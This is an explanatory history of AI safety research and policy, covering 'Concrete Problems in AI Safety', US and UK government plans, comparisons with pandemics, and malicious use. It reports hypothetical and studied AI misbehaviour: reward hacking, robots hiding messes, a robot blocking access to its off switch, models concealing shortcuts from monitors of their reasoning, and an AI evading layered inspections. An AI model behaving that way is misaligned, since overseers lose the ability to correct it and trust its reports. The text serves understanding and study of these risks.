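Verification and validity are easy to confuse, but a verified system can still be dangerous. A proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". For a car, φ might be that the road is dry and ψ that the car stops within 40 metres. Even if the proof is correct, the car can be dangerous because the road is icy, which makes φ false, or because ψ was the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues illustrated a wrong ψ with an example from a textbook that Russell co-wrote. A robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible can meet that requirement by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. The designer should have asked for a clean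 floor, but no proof could have revealed this, since nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

Engineers had already verified some ordinary software this way, including a complete operating-system kernel, the core program that runs a computer. AI systems are harder to verify because they learn and act in surroundings their designers only partly know. Self-modifying systems also face a logical obstacle from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A formal system powerful enough to be useful cannot, in the obvious way, prove that another system like itself is reliable, so a machine could not straightforwardly certify its own successor.

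Russell and colleagues justified the long-term half of their agenda by comparing it to home insurance. People insure a house without expecting it to burn down, and the chance of human-level AI "need not be high, merely non-negligible" to justify a modest investment. This was a shrewd argument to make to sceptics, because few of them claimed to be certain that such machines would never come. But it doesn't establish how much to spend, and human-level AI has no past record from which to estimate its probability, as house fires do. Some critics still called the agenda "anti-AI", which Russell and colleagues "vigorously" contested.

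### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

Seventeen months after the letter, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a narrower and more practical list of problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined an accident as unintended, harmful behaviour that can result from the poor design of an AI system. The definition excludes deliberate attacks. It requires no particular level of intelligence, so it applies to a program that sorts photographs as well as to one that runs a factory.

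"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design process goes wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. Oversight becomes a problem when the designer knows the right objective but can't check it often enough. Even with the right objective, the system may behave badly because it experiments dangerously while learning or meets conditions it never saw in training. The paper illustrates all five problems with an imagined robot that cleans an office.

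Side effects arise when the objective covers only part of what matters. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase whenever that saves time. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but cannot list everything else in the building. Amodei and colleagues hoped for a general penalty on changing the environment, and explained why simple versions fail. If the robot loses points for every change to the office since that morning, it will put back chairs that people have moved. The designer could instead compare the office with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous if the robot is already holding a heavy box. The designer could also penalise the robot for having much power over its surroundings. But a standard mathematical measure counts a button that cuts electricity to a million homes as very little power,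 because pressing it is a single yes-or-no choice. The penalty might also lead the robot to smash a vase now so that it no longer has the power to smash it later.

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the job. A robot that earns points for seeing no mess can switch off its camera or throw a sheet over the mess. If it earns points for each mess it cleans, it can make new ones. If the designer notices that hard-working robots use more bleach and decides to reward bleach use, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. In one real case, a program that evolved circuit designs by trial and error had to produce a circuit that kept time, and it produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

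Researchers considered several remedies, including a cap on the total reward, the use of several reward measures at once, and "trip wires", which are weaknesses that designers deliberately leave in a system so they can detect when it exploits one. None is a complete solution. A cap does not stop a robot from closing its eyes, and a sufficiently capable system might recognise a trip wire and cheat somewhere else.

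Scalable oversight concerns objectives that take too much time or effort to check every time. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and the surest way to learn the difference is to ask people, whose time is limited. Suppose a thorough inspection takes two hours and the robot needs 1,000 practice runs. Inspecting every run would take 2,000 hours, while inspecting only 20 would take 40. The robot then has to learn from those 20 inspections which easily observed signals, such as visible dirt or a satisfied remark, predict a good inspection result, and when those signals mislead. If the robot hides a mess under the rug, it gets a satisfied remark but fails the inspection, so even a few inspections give it a reason not to hide things.

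Safe exploration is a problem for any system that learns by trial and error. A cleaning robot, for example, should experiment with ways of mopping, but putting a wet mop in an electrical socket even once could destroy it.

The fifth problem, distributional shift, occurs when a system works in conditions unlike those of its training. A robot that has cleaned only factories may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap. The system may also be confident that it is doing well when it is doing badly. Some of the six had seen this in speech recognition, where a program trained on clear recordings made many mistakes on noisy ones and reported high confidence in its wrong answers. The six therefore wanted systems that often do well in new conditions and can detect when they are doing badly, so that they can act cautiously or ask for help.

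### Why the list left out superintelligence

Amodei and colleagues mentioned misspecified objectives in superintelligent machines but set them aside. They wrote that people could discuss accidents usefully without such extreme scenarios, which could cause "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They preferred problems that were ready for experiments with measurable results, which Omohundro's chess robot had not offered in 2008. For example, a researcher could put a simulated robot in a room full of vases, change the layout every time and count the breakages, or hide the score in a video game and see whether a program learned to play from occasional glimpses of it.

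"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that its five problems would become more serious as more systems learned from rewards, worked in complicated surroundings and acted without a person in between. It did not say that the extreme scenarios were wrong, and it described work on the five problems as likely to help with both short-term and long-term risks. This assumed that faults in simple systems resemble those in far more capable ones, which nobody could test in 2016.

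People with very different worries about AI supported research on some of the same problems. When the White House asked the public for advice on AI in the summer of 2016, Alex Kozak of X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, endorsed the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as the right ones for building "better and safer real-world products". Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute submitted four "shovel ready" topics for long-term safety, including two of the same five problems, reward hacking and scalable oversight. This overlap meant officials could support the work without deciding which of the two was right about the future. MIRI published excerpts from both submissions.

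### Safety engineering in Washington and London

Amodei presented the paper at a White House workshop on safety and control, and several other speakers referred to it. The National Science and Technology Council then reprinted all five problems, including the robot example, in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council had set superintelligence aside, but it treated these problems as work to do now.

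Experts at the workshops had told the council that worries about safety and control were among the main obstacles to using AI in practice. Better safety methods would therefore help AI progress by letting companies sell more of it. The council wrote that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if practitioners could not justify confidence in it. It thought the hardest step was moving from the "closed world" of the laboratory to the "open world", where a system meets things its designers never expected.

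One of its examples was a program that wrote captions for photographs and labelled some close-up pictures of dark-skinned people "gorilla". The developers had tested the program and found it accurate on a high percentage of all photos, but a high average can hide a rare error that does great harm. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, advised developers to make a long list of bad outcomes and write a special test for each. This would probably have caught the captioning error, but such a list covers only the failures that somebody has thought of. Amodei and colleagues had looked for an alternative to a list when they asked how to protect the office without "manually specifying everything the robot should not disturb".

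The council summed up the robot's troubles as a lack of common sense. That description fits a robot that puts a wet mop in a socket, but it fits reward hacking poorly. A robot may cover a mess with a sheet because doing so earns points, even if it understands that its owner wants the mess gone. More common sense might only make it better at hiding the mess.

The council looked for a remedy in the building of aircraft, power plants, bridges and vehicles. Engineers in these fields know how to verify a design, manage risk and write a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Engineering fields tend to begin as a craft for talented amateurs, become a trade with rules of thumb and end as a profession with theory and formal training. The council thought machine learning was still "as much art as science". It recommended that AI professionals, safety professionals and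 their societies work together towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering", but named no agency, budget or deadline.

The UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee gave the paper by Amodei and colleagues one sentence. It reported more on verification, about which its witnesses were pessimistic. A network of British robotics researchers called the task "extremely challenging" because designers increasingly intended their systems to keep learning after release. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, saw "no clear paths" to verifying a system whose behaviour changes over time. Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, partly blamed his own field for competing for slightly better scores on standard tasks and treating understanding the results as secondary.

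The "kill switch" that the MPs mentioned shows how researchers turned a frightening idea into an engineering problem. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute had studied what happens when people repeatedly interrupt a machine that learns from rewards. Suppose a robot earns a point for every box it moves, and staff stop it whenever it works near the stairs. It earns fewer points there, so it learns to avoid the stairs, and it could equally learn to avoid the staff. Orseau and Armstrong's solution was to make the robot learn as if the interruptions would not happen again, so that they do not affect its preferences. They proved that some learning methods already have this property and that others can be modified to have it. Their proofs concerned idealised learners, although the newspapers' term "kill switch" suggests a device that was ready to install.

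### The American research plans of 2016 and 2019

In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council published a second document, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, which set priorities for federally funded research. The fourth of its seven strategies was to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. The plan listed four sources of trouble: environments too complex to test exhaustively, behaviour that emerges from learning after release, goals that don't match what the programmer intended, and unpredictable users. The list came from a Pentagon presentation on autonomous systems, so the military had also identified the problem of misspecified goals.

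The strategy ends with a short passage on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". Here the drafters wrote that AI systems might eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", with software rather than programmers making substantial changes to itself. They called for research on four kinds of protection:

- monitors that check whether a system still behaves as its designers originally intended;
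- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it;
- methods for a system to infer what its users value;
- values that provably survive when a system modifies itself.

The plan turned Good's intelligence explosion and Omohundro's worry about changing goals into a list of four things to fund, though it set aside no money for any of them. The companion report had recommended research on longer-term capabilities, and the list shows what that research might be.

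Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny led the task force that drafted the plan. Matheny directed IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. He had earlier worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and in 2007 he published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. The task force had a dozen or so members and did not sign individual paragraphs, so it is unclear whether he wrote the passage. But his position does show that concern about extreme risks had reached senior officials, even while official reports were playing them down.

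The Trump administration asked for comments on the plan and updated it in June 2019. Nearly 50 people and organisations responded, and none wanted to remove any of the strategies. The updated version, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), repeats the long-term passage word for word. It adds that methods for containing and evaluating AI must "scale to match the capability and complexity of AI", and that solutions to the newly discovered safety and security problems "remain elusive".

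The list of what agencies had started since 2016 under the safety strategy is a better guide to priorities. The Department of Transportation had issued guidance on automated vehicles, the Pentagon had promised to lead in military ethics and AI safety, and IARPA and the Pentagon's research agency had announced three programmes to defend AI systems against attack. No programme on the list dealt with self-modifying systems or with inferring people's values. The long-term passage had remained in the strategy for three years, through a change of government, but judging by the list it had not led to any project.

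### A system that resists correction

The engineering description of AI accidents can replace the older fear of losing control only if it covers the case where the cleaning robot parks in front of the cupboard that contains its off switch. Experts who advised the White House disagreed about whether it does.

AAAI, the society of AI researchers, called for a discipline of AI safety engineering and argued that losing control of AI is "no different from loss of control of other autonomous or semi-autonomous systems". The robot at the cupboard fits the definition of an accident, since nobody intended the behaviour and poor design caused it. As with the vase, the cause is a gap in the objective. It gives no value to people's ability to correct the robot, so the robot sacrifices that ability to finish its work. Amodei and colleagues added that a system may have an incentive to "coerce or harm"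 a person who hands out its rewards. Russell and colleagues called systems that do not resist correction "corrigible" and considered research on them tractable.

Andrew Critch of MIRI doubted that ordinary methods would be enough. He wrote that in machine learning it is often quicker to build something and see what happens than to work out the result in advance, but that nobody should approach a superintelligent machine that way. He wanted researchers to borrow from computer security, where people spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems because they expect an intelligent opponent to look for gaps.

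If two independent inspections each miss one fault in 100, together they miss about one in 10,000. Aircraft engineers can rely on this reasoning because where a wing cracks does not depend on where inspectors look. But an AI system that gains by getting past both inspections will favour behaviour that both miss, so one in 10,000 is a poor estimate of how many faults will go undetected.

Both answers are partly right. The definition of an accident covers a system that resists correction, but the methods the council admired in bridges and aircraft were developed for faults that do not react to being inspected. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly accepts that some general software safety methods apply to AI, but not that they are enough. Amodei and colleagues wrote that developers could often correct reward hacking by trial and error in "today's relatively simple systems",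 but warned that it might become more severe in complex ones. Bostrom's institute had made resistance to shutdown one of four topics. Amodei and colleagues did not include it among their five problems but mentioned it in a parenthesis under side effects, as interesting "in its own right", so an official who knew only the five problems could easily have missed it.

Reward hacking remains unsolved. Developers can penalise a model for the shortcuts it describes in its written reasoning, but the model may learn to keep taking them without mentioning them.

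## The comparison with pandemics

In October 2016, while his officials were recommending a field of AI safety engineering, President Barack Obama suggested that governments might use public health as a model, watching for dangerous software and responding to it much as they do with new diseases. Other writers compared AI with pandemics because they thought both could do harm on a similar scale, and they listed the two together as global catastrophic risks. These comparisons are independent, because risks of similar scale can require different responses. For example, an asteroid could kill as many people as a plague, but vaccines wouldn't protect anyone from the impact.

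### Obama's interview with Wired

Obama guest-edited the November 2016 issue of the magazine Wired and chose Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, to discuss AI with him. Wired's editor, Scott Dadich, moderated the conversation. According to MIT News, Wired published it online on 12 October, the same day as the White House report.

Dadich asked about Musk's and Bostrom's concern that AI might outpace people's ability to understand it. In the excerpts that the Future of Humanity Institute reprinted, Obama began with specialised AI, which he considered a more immediate problem and a solvable one. He said that if a computer can play Go, an algorithm that maximises profits on the New York Stock Exchange is "probably within sight". Whoever had it first could "bring down the stock market pretty quickly", or at least make people doubt its integrity. He then imagined an algorithm whose only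 job was to get into the nuclear codes and launch missiles. He said "you've got problems" if such an algorithm taught itself and was very effective.

AlphaGo's success at Go is weaker evidence than it sounds that a program could master the stock exchange. Go has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, so AlphaGo could practise against itself millions of times. Traders have hidden information, and they change their behaviour when somebody starts to win. Still, a program can crash a market without mastering it. Obama's missile example is closer to Bostrom's fear than he acknowledged, because it also involves a very capable system pursuing one goal without regard for anything else. The main difference is that in Obama's version an enemy chose the goal.

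Obama said he had instructed his national security team not to "worry as much yet about machines taking over the world", and to worry instead about hostile governments and groups that might use AI to break into computer systems. He thought defending against them was much like existing cybersecurity work, except that the attackers would be better equipped. He also said that international rules on cybersecurity and AI were at an early stage, partly because attack and defence are hard to tell apart.

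Obama did discuss machines that become cleverer than people and decide they have no use for humans, and he joked about the film *The Matrix*. Dice's *Obama Talks Artificial Intelligence, Jobs* (2016) reported his impression from his top science advisers that this was still "a reasonably long way away". Ito generally agreed, but said that a few people saw a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years. He thought general AI would require a dozen or two breakthroughs, which people could monitor as a warning. Obama replied that "you just have to have somebody close to the power cord", ready to pull it out of the wall.

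Ito's warning system would have been hard to use. Much of the progress over the next ten years came from training one kind of network, the transformer, with more data and more computing power, so observers had few separate breakthroughs to count. Obama's joke repeats Turing's idea of cutting the power at the right moment. That works for a single machine in a known place if someone beside it recognises the danger in time. Later in the same interview, Obama compared AI threats to epidemics, which nobody can stop that way.

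### Public health in place of walls

In *President Obama Talks About AI Risk, Cybersecurity, and More*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2016) quoted Obama's comparison of cybersecurity with pandemics. Obama said that people traditionally think of security as armour or walls, but that he increasingly looked to medicine. The threat in cybersecurity is "not a bunch of tanks rolling at you", he said, but many systems that a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, may get into. He spent a lot of time worrying about pandemics, and said that no wall would keep out the next lethal airborne flu. He wanted public health systems in all parts of the world, triggers that alert officials when something new emerges, and quick procedures for making vaccines. He thought the same model could help with cybersecurity, and that much of it might then help with "the AI threats".

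Obama compared diseases with computer worms first, then extended the comparison to AI in half a sentence. The first comparison is close, and some of the mathematics is the same. If no computers were protected, each infected one might infect four others. If owners have protected 75% of all computers, three of those four attempts fail, so each infected computer infects only one more and the outbreak stops growing. With more than 75% protected, it shrinks. The same calculation gives the share of people a country must vaccinate against a disease that each patient would otherwise pass to four others.

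Borders do little to stop a disease or a computer worm, because travellers and network traffic cross them all the time. In both cases, an early report from one country gives the others time to prepare. A new disease spreads fastest where nobody has immunity, and a worm spreads fastest where many computers run the same faulty program. A software repair is easier to distribute than a vaccine, because a company can send it to all its customers at almost no cost, whereas a vaccine needs factories, refrigerators and nurses.

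Other features of epidemics do not carry over. People who recover from a disease often become immune, so an epidemic eventually runs short of people to infect. Computers have no natural immunity, and one that has been cleaned but not patched can catch the same worm again within minutes. A virus can evolve to escape a vaccine, but it cannot plan, for example by studying a country's vaccination programme and waiting for a week when the hospitals are full. A human attacker can do something like this, and so could an AI system if quarantine would obstruct its goal.

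Some of Schneier's readers were doubtful. One did not expect a pandemic model to be much use even for ordinary cybersecurity, and wondered whether Obama had really said "AV", for antivirus. Another thought the comparison made sense, and added that security measures can damage the society they are supposed to protect, just as an overactive immune system attacks the body.

The response to Covid-19 later showed how Obama's approach could work against an actual disease. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, less than two weeks after the first official report of the outbreak, and regulators authorised the first widely used vaccines that December, far sooner than for any earlier disease. But the vaccines still took most of a year, and by then the virus had spread to nearly every country.

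### A worm, a flawed model and a superintelligence

Turchin and Denkenberger wrote in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that public debate about AI risk tended to concentrate either on mild harms such as unemployment or on extinction by a paperclip maximiser. They found the possible catastrophes far more varied, and sorted them by how intelligent the system is and what kind of agent it is. Obama's comparison with pandemics fits some of these catastrophes better than others.

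The comparison with pandemics works best for a simple worm. In January 2003, infections from a worm called Slammer at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and it reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Similarly, a vaccine does little good until people receive it. But a trigger that alerts a government official is too slow for an outbreak that lasts ten minutes, so the response would have to be automatic. Slammer also used only one weakness. If an AI system directed a worm and found new weaknesses as it spread, each patch would protect computers against only one of its methods.

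The second case is a flawed model that many organizations use. Suppose thousands of hospitals rely on one company's model to recommend doses of medicine, and the model makes a dangerous error for one in 10,000 patients. Every hospital got the flaw from the same supplier, so it does not spread from one hospital to the next. This is more like a contaminated batch of medicine than like flu, and it calls for a recall rather than a quarantine.

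Surveillance helps people find the causes of rare errors. A hospital that treats 2,000 patients a year with the model would see the error about once every five years and might blame bad luck. If 1,000 such hospitals pooled their reports, they would see about 200 cases a year and could find the cause.

A recall may still come too late. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, with no attacker or advanced AI involved. It withdrew the update in less than 80 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Hospitals would also need another way to choose doses while the model was out of use. Ordinary engineering is more helpful here than public health, since it recommends keeping a backup of a different design.

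Most of the pandemic model fails against a superintelligence of the kind Bostrom feared. Doctors learn about a new disease from its first patients, but a machine that hid its aims would produce no early cases to learn from. Researchers develop vaccines by studying the virus, but nobody could study a superintelligence before one existed. Researchers could study weaker systems, but this would help only if the superintelligence had similar faults.

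*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, describes three layers of defence against a catastrophe: preventing it, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough that some people survive. Obama's triggers and rapid vaccines belong mainly to the second layer. If a superintelligence could act faster than people can respond, and would leave nobody able to rebuild, protection would depend almost entirely on prevention.

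Disease policy also includes prevention. In October 2014, for example, Obama's government paused new funding for certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and the pause lasted until December 2017. The closest equivalent for superintelligence would be to delay some AI research until laboratories could show that it was safe. Obama did not draw this parallel when he proposed the public health model, and his science council was asking for faster progress in AI.

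### AI and pandemics on the same lists

Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, compared AI with an engineered virus in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. He thought a virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate was more certain to appear than superhuman machine intelligence, but much less likely to kill everyone. For that reason he considered machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He also thought a machine might get rid of people without wishing them harm, just as people wash bacteria off their hands.

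Altman's remedies resembled the rules for a high-security virus laboratory more than a vaccination campaign. He wanted governments to monitor the most advanced projects. He suggested that, beyond a certain point, regulators could require developers to work only on computers without a network connection and to have a person approve each round of an AI's self-improvement. He was not very optimistic that such safeguards would prevent anything except accidental errors.

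In February 2015, Sweden's Global Challenges Foundation tried to put numbers on the comparison in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, a report written mainly by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong. It covers risks ranging from asteroids to bad global government. Pamlin and Armstrong defined an "infinite impact" as the end of all human life, or a collapse into great suffering from which civilisation never recovers. They defined an "infinite threshold" as a disaster big enough to start a chain of events that could end that way, which for a pandemic meant roughly two billion deaths. They gave a probability for each over the next 100 years.

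| Risk | Reaching the threshold | Infinite impact | Share of threshold disasters that end in infinite impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 1 in 100 |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% | about 1 in 77 |
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% | all |

The last column, which follows from the other two, implies that resilience is a strong defence against pandemics but does not protect against AI. Pamlin and Armstrong expected civilisation to recover from almost any natural pandemic, because a disease leaves roads, power stations and farmland intact. They treated AI as close to "all or nothing" because they thought a machine that could push the world past the threshold could probably also prevent recovery.

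The figures for AI are very weak evidence. Their range starts at zero, which allows for the possibility that the danger does not exist, and extends to a probability at which AI would be 100,000 times as likely as a natural pandemic to have an infinite impact. Pamlin and Armstrong called AI the risk about which the least is known. They added that the only estimates came from a small group that included many "people with a passion for AI".

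Their all-or-nothing assumption also leaves out the case of a flawed model that everyone uses, which could cause widespread harm without ending civilisation. They defined risk as probability multiplied by impact, but that formula cannot rank dangers whose impact is infinite, because any probability above zero gives an infinite result. A reader who wants to compare an asteroid with AI has to rely on the probabilities, where the evidence on AI is poorest.

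In the foundation's next report, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) used a lower threshold and a shorter period. They looked at events that would kill about a tenth of the world's population or do comparable damage. According to ScienceAlert, they thought pandemics and nuclear war were the most likely of these over the next five years, and put AI in a less likely group with extreme climate change and failed attempts to engineer the climate. IBTimes UK quotes their view that biotechnology could produce pathogens far worse than natural ones, while AI could cause "massive disruption" only "in the longer run".

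Covid-19 arrived within four years but killed well under 1% of the world's population, far short of their definition. The 1918 flu killed 3% to 5% and also fell short. The Black Death, which may have killed a fifth of the world's people, is one of the few pandemics that would qualify. Pandemic forecasters still have a historical record to start from, which forecasters of AI catastrophe lacked.

The people who put AI on these lists were also not independent of one another. Armstrong and one of the 2016 report's five authors worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and Altman recommended Bostrom's book to his readers. Funders also grouped AI with pandemics. GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) listed pandemics, advanced AI, geoengineering and geomagnetic storms among the concerns of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker. Agreement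 among the lists is weaker evidence than it seems if their authors had read the same book and attended the same workshops.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked the defence, state and homeland security departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence about long-range threats. They named more than 210, which GAO grouped into 26 threats in four categories for *National Security* (2018). ExecutiveGov's *GAO Develops Four Categories for Long-Range National Security Threats* reported that AI came under "dual-use technologies", along with quantum information systems and unmanned vehicles. Infectious disease was in another category, with climate change and migration.

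The agencies therefore considered AI and disease serious problems, but of different kinds. They saw AI as a tool that rivals might use against the United States, and disease as something that might strike the country. Their list is not evidence that they expected an AI catastrophe as large as a pandemic.

### The 2023 statement and official language since

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hundreds of prominent people signed it, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025). They included Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

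The sentence compares the importance of the risks and leaves open how to reduce them, so signatories could agree on it whether they favoured disease-style surveillance, arms treaties or technical research. It also groups harms of different sizes. It names extinction as the risk from AI, but on the Global Challenges Foundation's figures a natural pandemic is far more likely to kill billions than to end humanity. "Societal-scale" is broad enough to cover both. A pandemic engineered to be as deadly as possible, like Altman's virus, would be a closer match for the danger the signatories had in mind.

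Officials soon took up the comparison. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her State of the Union address that September. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency requested an assessment of catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. The resulting report, RAND (2024), covered AI alongside severe pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. Six years earlier, the GAO had placed AI and infectious disease in separate categories.

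Governments gave safety a prominent place at their AI summits in 2023 and 2024, but Brookings reported that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit of February 2025. Brookings welcomed the change, arguing that other harms were more urgent and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at even an ordinary technician's level. By November 2026, METR's assessment of Anthropic had made that claim about AI agents out of date.

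Official texts still covered extreme risks after Paris. Companies that follow the European code of practice of July 2025 are expected to assess the risk of loss of control and whether a model could help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Here an engineered pandemic is one of the harms that AI might cause. In 2015, Pamlin and Armstrong had mentioned that possibility only in general terms, writing that AI might bring the risks of every technology it made possible.

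## AI as a security threat: attackers, weapons and arms races

Defence ministries and intelligence agencies had long experience of people who might try to make a weapon such as a pathogen, and AI could give those people a better tool. Obama had told his security team to worry more about them than about machines taking over. People who described AI as a security threat had three main worries. Some expected criminals, terrorists and hostile states to attack more often because AI made attacks cheaper. Others objected to weapons that choose their own targets. Many officials were most afraid that a rival country would get better AI first. One speech might mention all three worries, but they can lead to opposite policies. Someone who fears a rival may want to quickly build the same systems that someone who fears autonomous weapons wants armies to avoid.

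### Cheaper attacks

In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council presented AI mostly as a benefit to computer security. It reasoned that designing and running a secure system takes a great deal of experts' time, so many more organisations could afford strong protection if software did part of the work. It also expected AI to play a growing role in attacks, but discussed only defence in any detail. Its main evidence was the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the final that August, programs competed to find and repair software flaws without human help, though a program that finds flaws is equally useful to attackers.

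*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) examined how people could use AI to deliberately harm the security of others. Its 26 authors, including Dafoe and Amodei, came from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and other institutions. They considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They left out accidents, mass unemployment and races between developers, although they called the dangers of such races "real, important, and urgent".

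Their central argument is that AI lowers the cost of attacks. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that looks trustworthy to steal money or passwords. In ordinary phishing, the attacker sends one crude message to huge numbers of people and makes a profit even though hardly anyone falls for it. In spear phishing, the attacker writes to one person, perhaps in a colleague's name. This works far more often, but somebody has to research the victim first. If the research and writing cost $50 per victim and one message in ten succeeds, each success costs $500, so the attacker profits only from victims who lose more than that. If a program does the same work for ten cents, each success costs $1, and almost anyone with a bank account is worth attacking.

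Brundage and colleagues therefore expected more people to carry out such attacks, and existing attackers to carry them out more often and against victims who had not been worth the effort before. An attacker might no longer need to speak the victim's language. The researchers also thought AI would make people more willing to attack, because a person who acts through a machine is harder to trace and doesn't have to face the victim.

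AI makes defence cheaper as well as attack, so cheaper attacks will not necessarily succeed more often. Google, for example, can protect all its customers with one spam filter trained on all their messages, which no customer could do alone. But attackers can also learn from defenders' tools, by uploading many versions of a malicious program to VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with more than 60 security tools, and keeping the version that the tools miss. Brundage and colleagues did not claim to know which side would gain more in the long run, but they expected defenders to do well where a solution was visible and somebody had a reason to pay for it.

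One of their invented scenarios shows how an average can mislead, because AI strengthens the best defenders and leaves everyone else worse off. Large companies use AI to find flaws in their own software, and their systems become safer. A year or two later, criminals use the same methods to spread a program that locks people's devices until they pay €300. Computers with up-to-date software mostly resist it, but hundreds of millions of older phones and household gadgets do not. Software companies stop the outbreak by breaking into the infected machines, which ruins millions more devices.

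In early 2018, nearly all of these threats were still predictions. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI, although 62% of people surveyed at the Black Hat security conference expected one within a year. Researchers at the company ZeroFox had built a program that wrote tweets tailored to each reader's interests, and many readers clicked on the links. The winner of the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the White House council had found promising, did poorly against human experts.

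By the end of 2026, AI could break into whole networks. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. A model had first completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network only that April. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the quickest run used about $50 of computing, which would buy very little of a skilled intruder's time.

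These results strongly support the argument about cost. They are weaker evidence of what would happen to a real company, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. They also don't show whether attackers or defenders gain more. A company could run the same model against its own network for the same price, but it would have to do so before criminals did and then fix the weaknesses the model found.

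### Robots, forged videos and surveillance

Attackers can also use AI to injure people. Brundage and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that follows a ministry's own cleaning robots in from the car park. It collects litter and sweeps corridors with them until it recognises the finance minister, then drives up to her and explodes. The police trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, where the buyer paid in cash, and they have no further leads.

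Amodei's earlier work on accidents also used a cleaning robot, but that one did harm because its designers had made a mistake. The robot at the ministry does what its owner wants, so better objectives and more testing would not have saved the minister. Misuse needs other remedies, such as checks on who buys robots and on which machines may enter a building. Accidents and misuse overlap when an attacker exploits a fault. Researchers could make a program mistake a stop sign for something else by changing a few pixels in the image. If thousands of cars run the same program, one such trick could make all of them fail.

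Brundage and colleagues counted forged videos of leaders, propaganda written for individual voters, and mass surveillance among the political threats. They thought people would be much harder to protect from manipulation than computers from intrusion, because human judgement cannot be patched like software.

In one of their stories, police arrest a man who has posted angry complaints online and bought smoke bombs for a protest. A system that predicts civil disorder has flagged him, and an officer tells him that nobody can argue with 99.9% accuracy. But a system that accurate can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. If it checks ten million people and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it flags about 10,000 harmless people. If only 100 of the ten million are dangerous, about 99% of the people it flags are harmless.

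The arrest is also hard to classify. Brundage and colleagues counted as misuse any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. The man would call the system an attack on him, while the government would say that it protects society from him. Security agencies can help against burglars and foreign hackers, but they are poorly placed to protect people from a system they use themselves.

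Most of these harms are small and frequent, and Brundage and colleagues thought they might add up to a steady level of minor and moderate attacks that erodes trust. They expected worse if highly capable systems became easy to obtain, because a few people could then give such a system a destructive goal and do damage that had once required a state. Misuse on that scale is a catastrophic risk, and it makes secrecy more appealing. Researchers could reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks, often with the help of published code, so Brundage and colleagues suggested that researchers in sensitive areas should assess the risks before publishing and sometimes restrict access.

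In February 2019 OpenAI, where three of the 26 had worked, similarly withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to produce deceptive text. It released the full version that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI's experience could not show whether the delay had prevented some harm or there had been little to prevent. The same uncertainty affects any precaution against attackers that appears to work.

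### The Pentagon's rules of 2012

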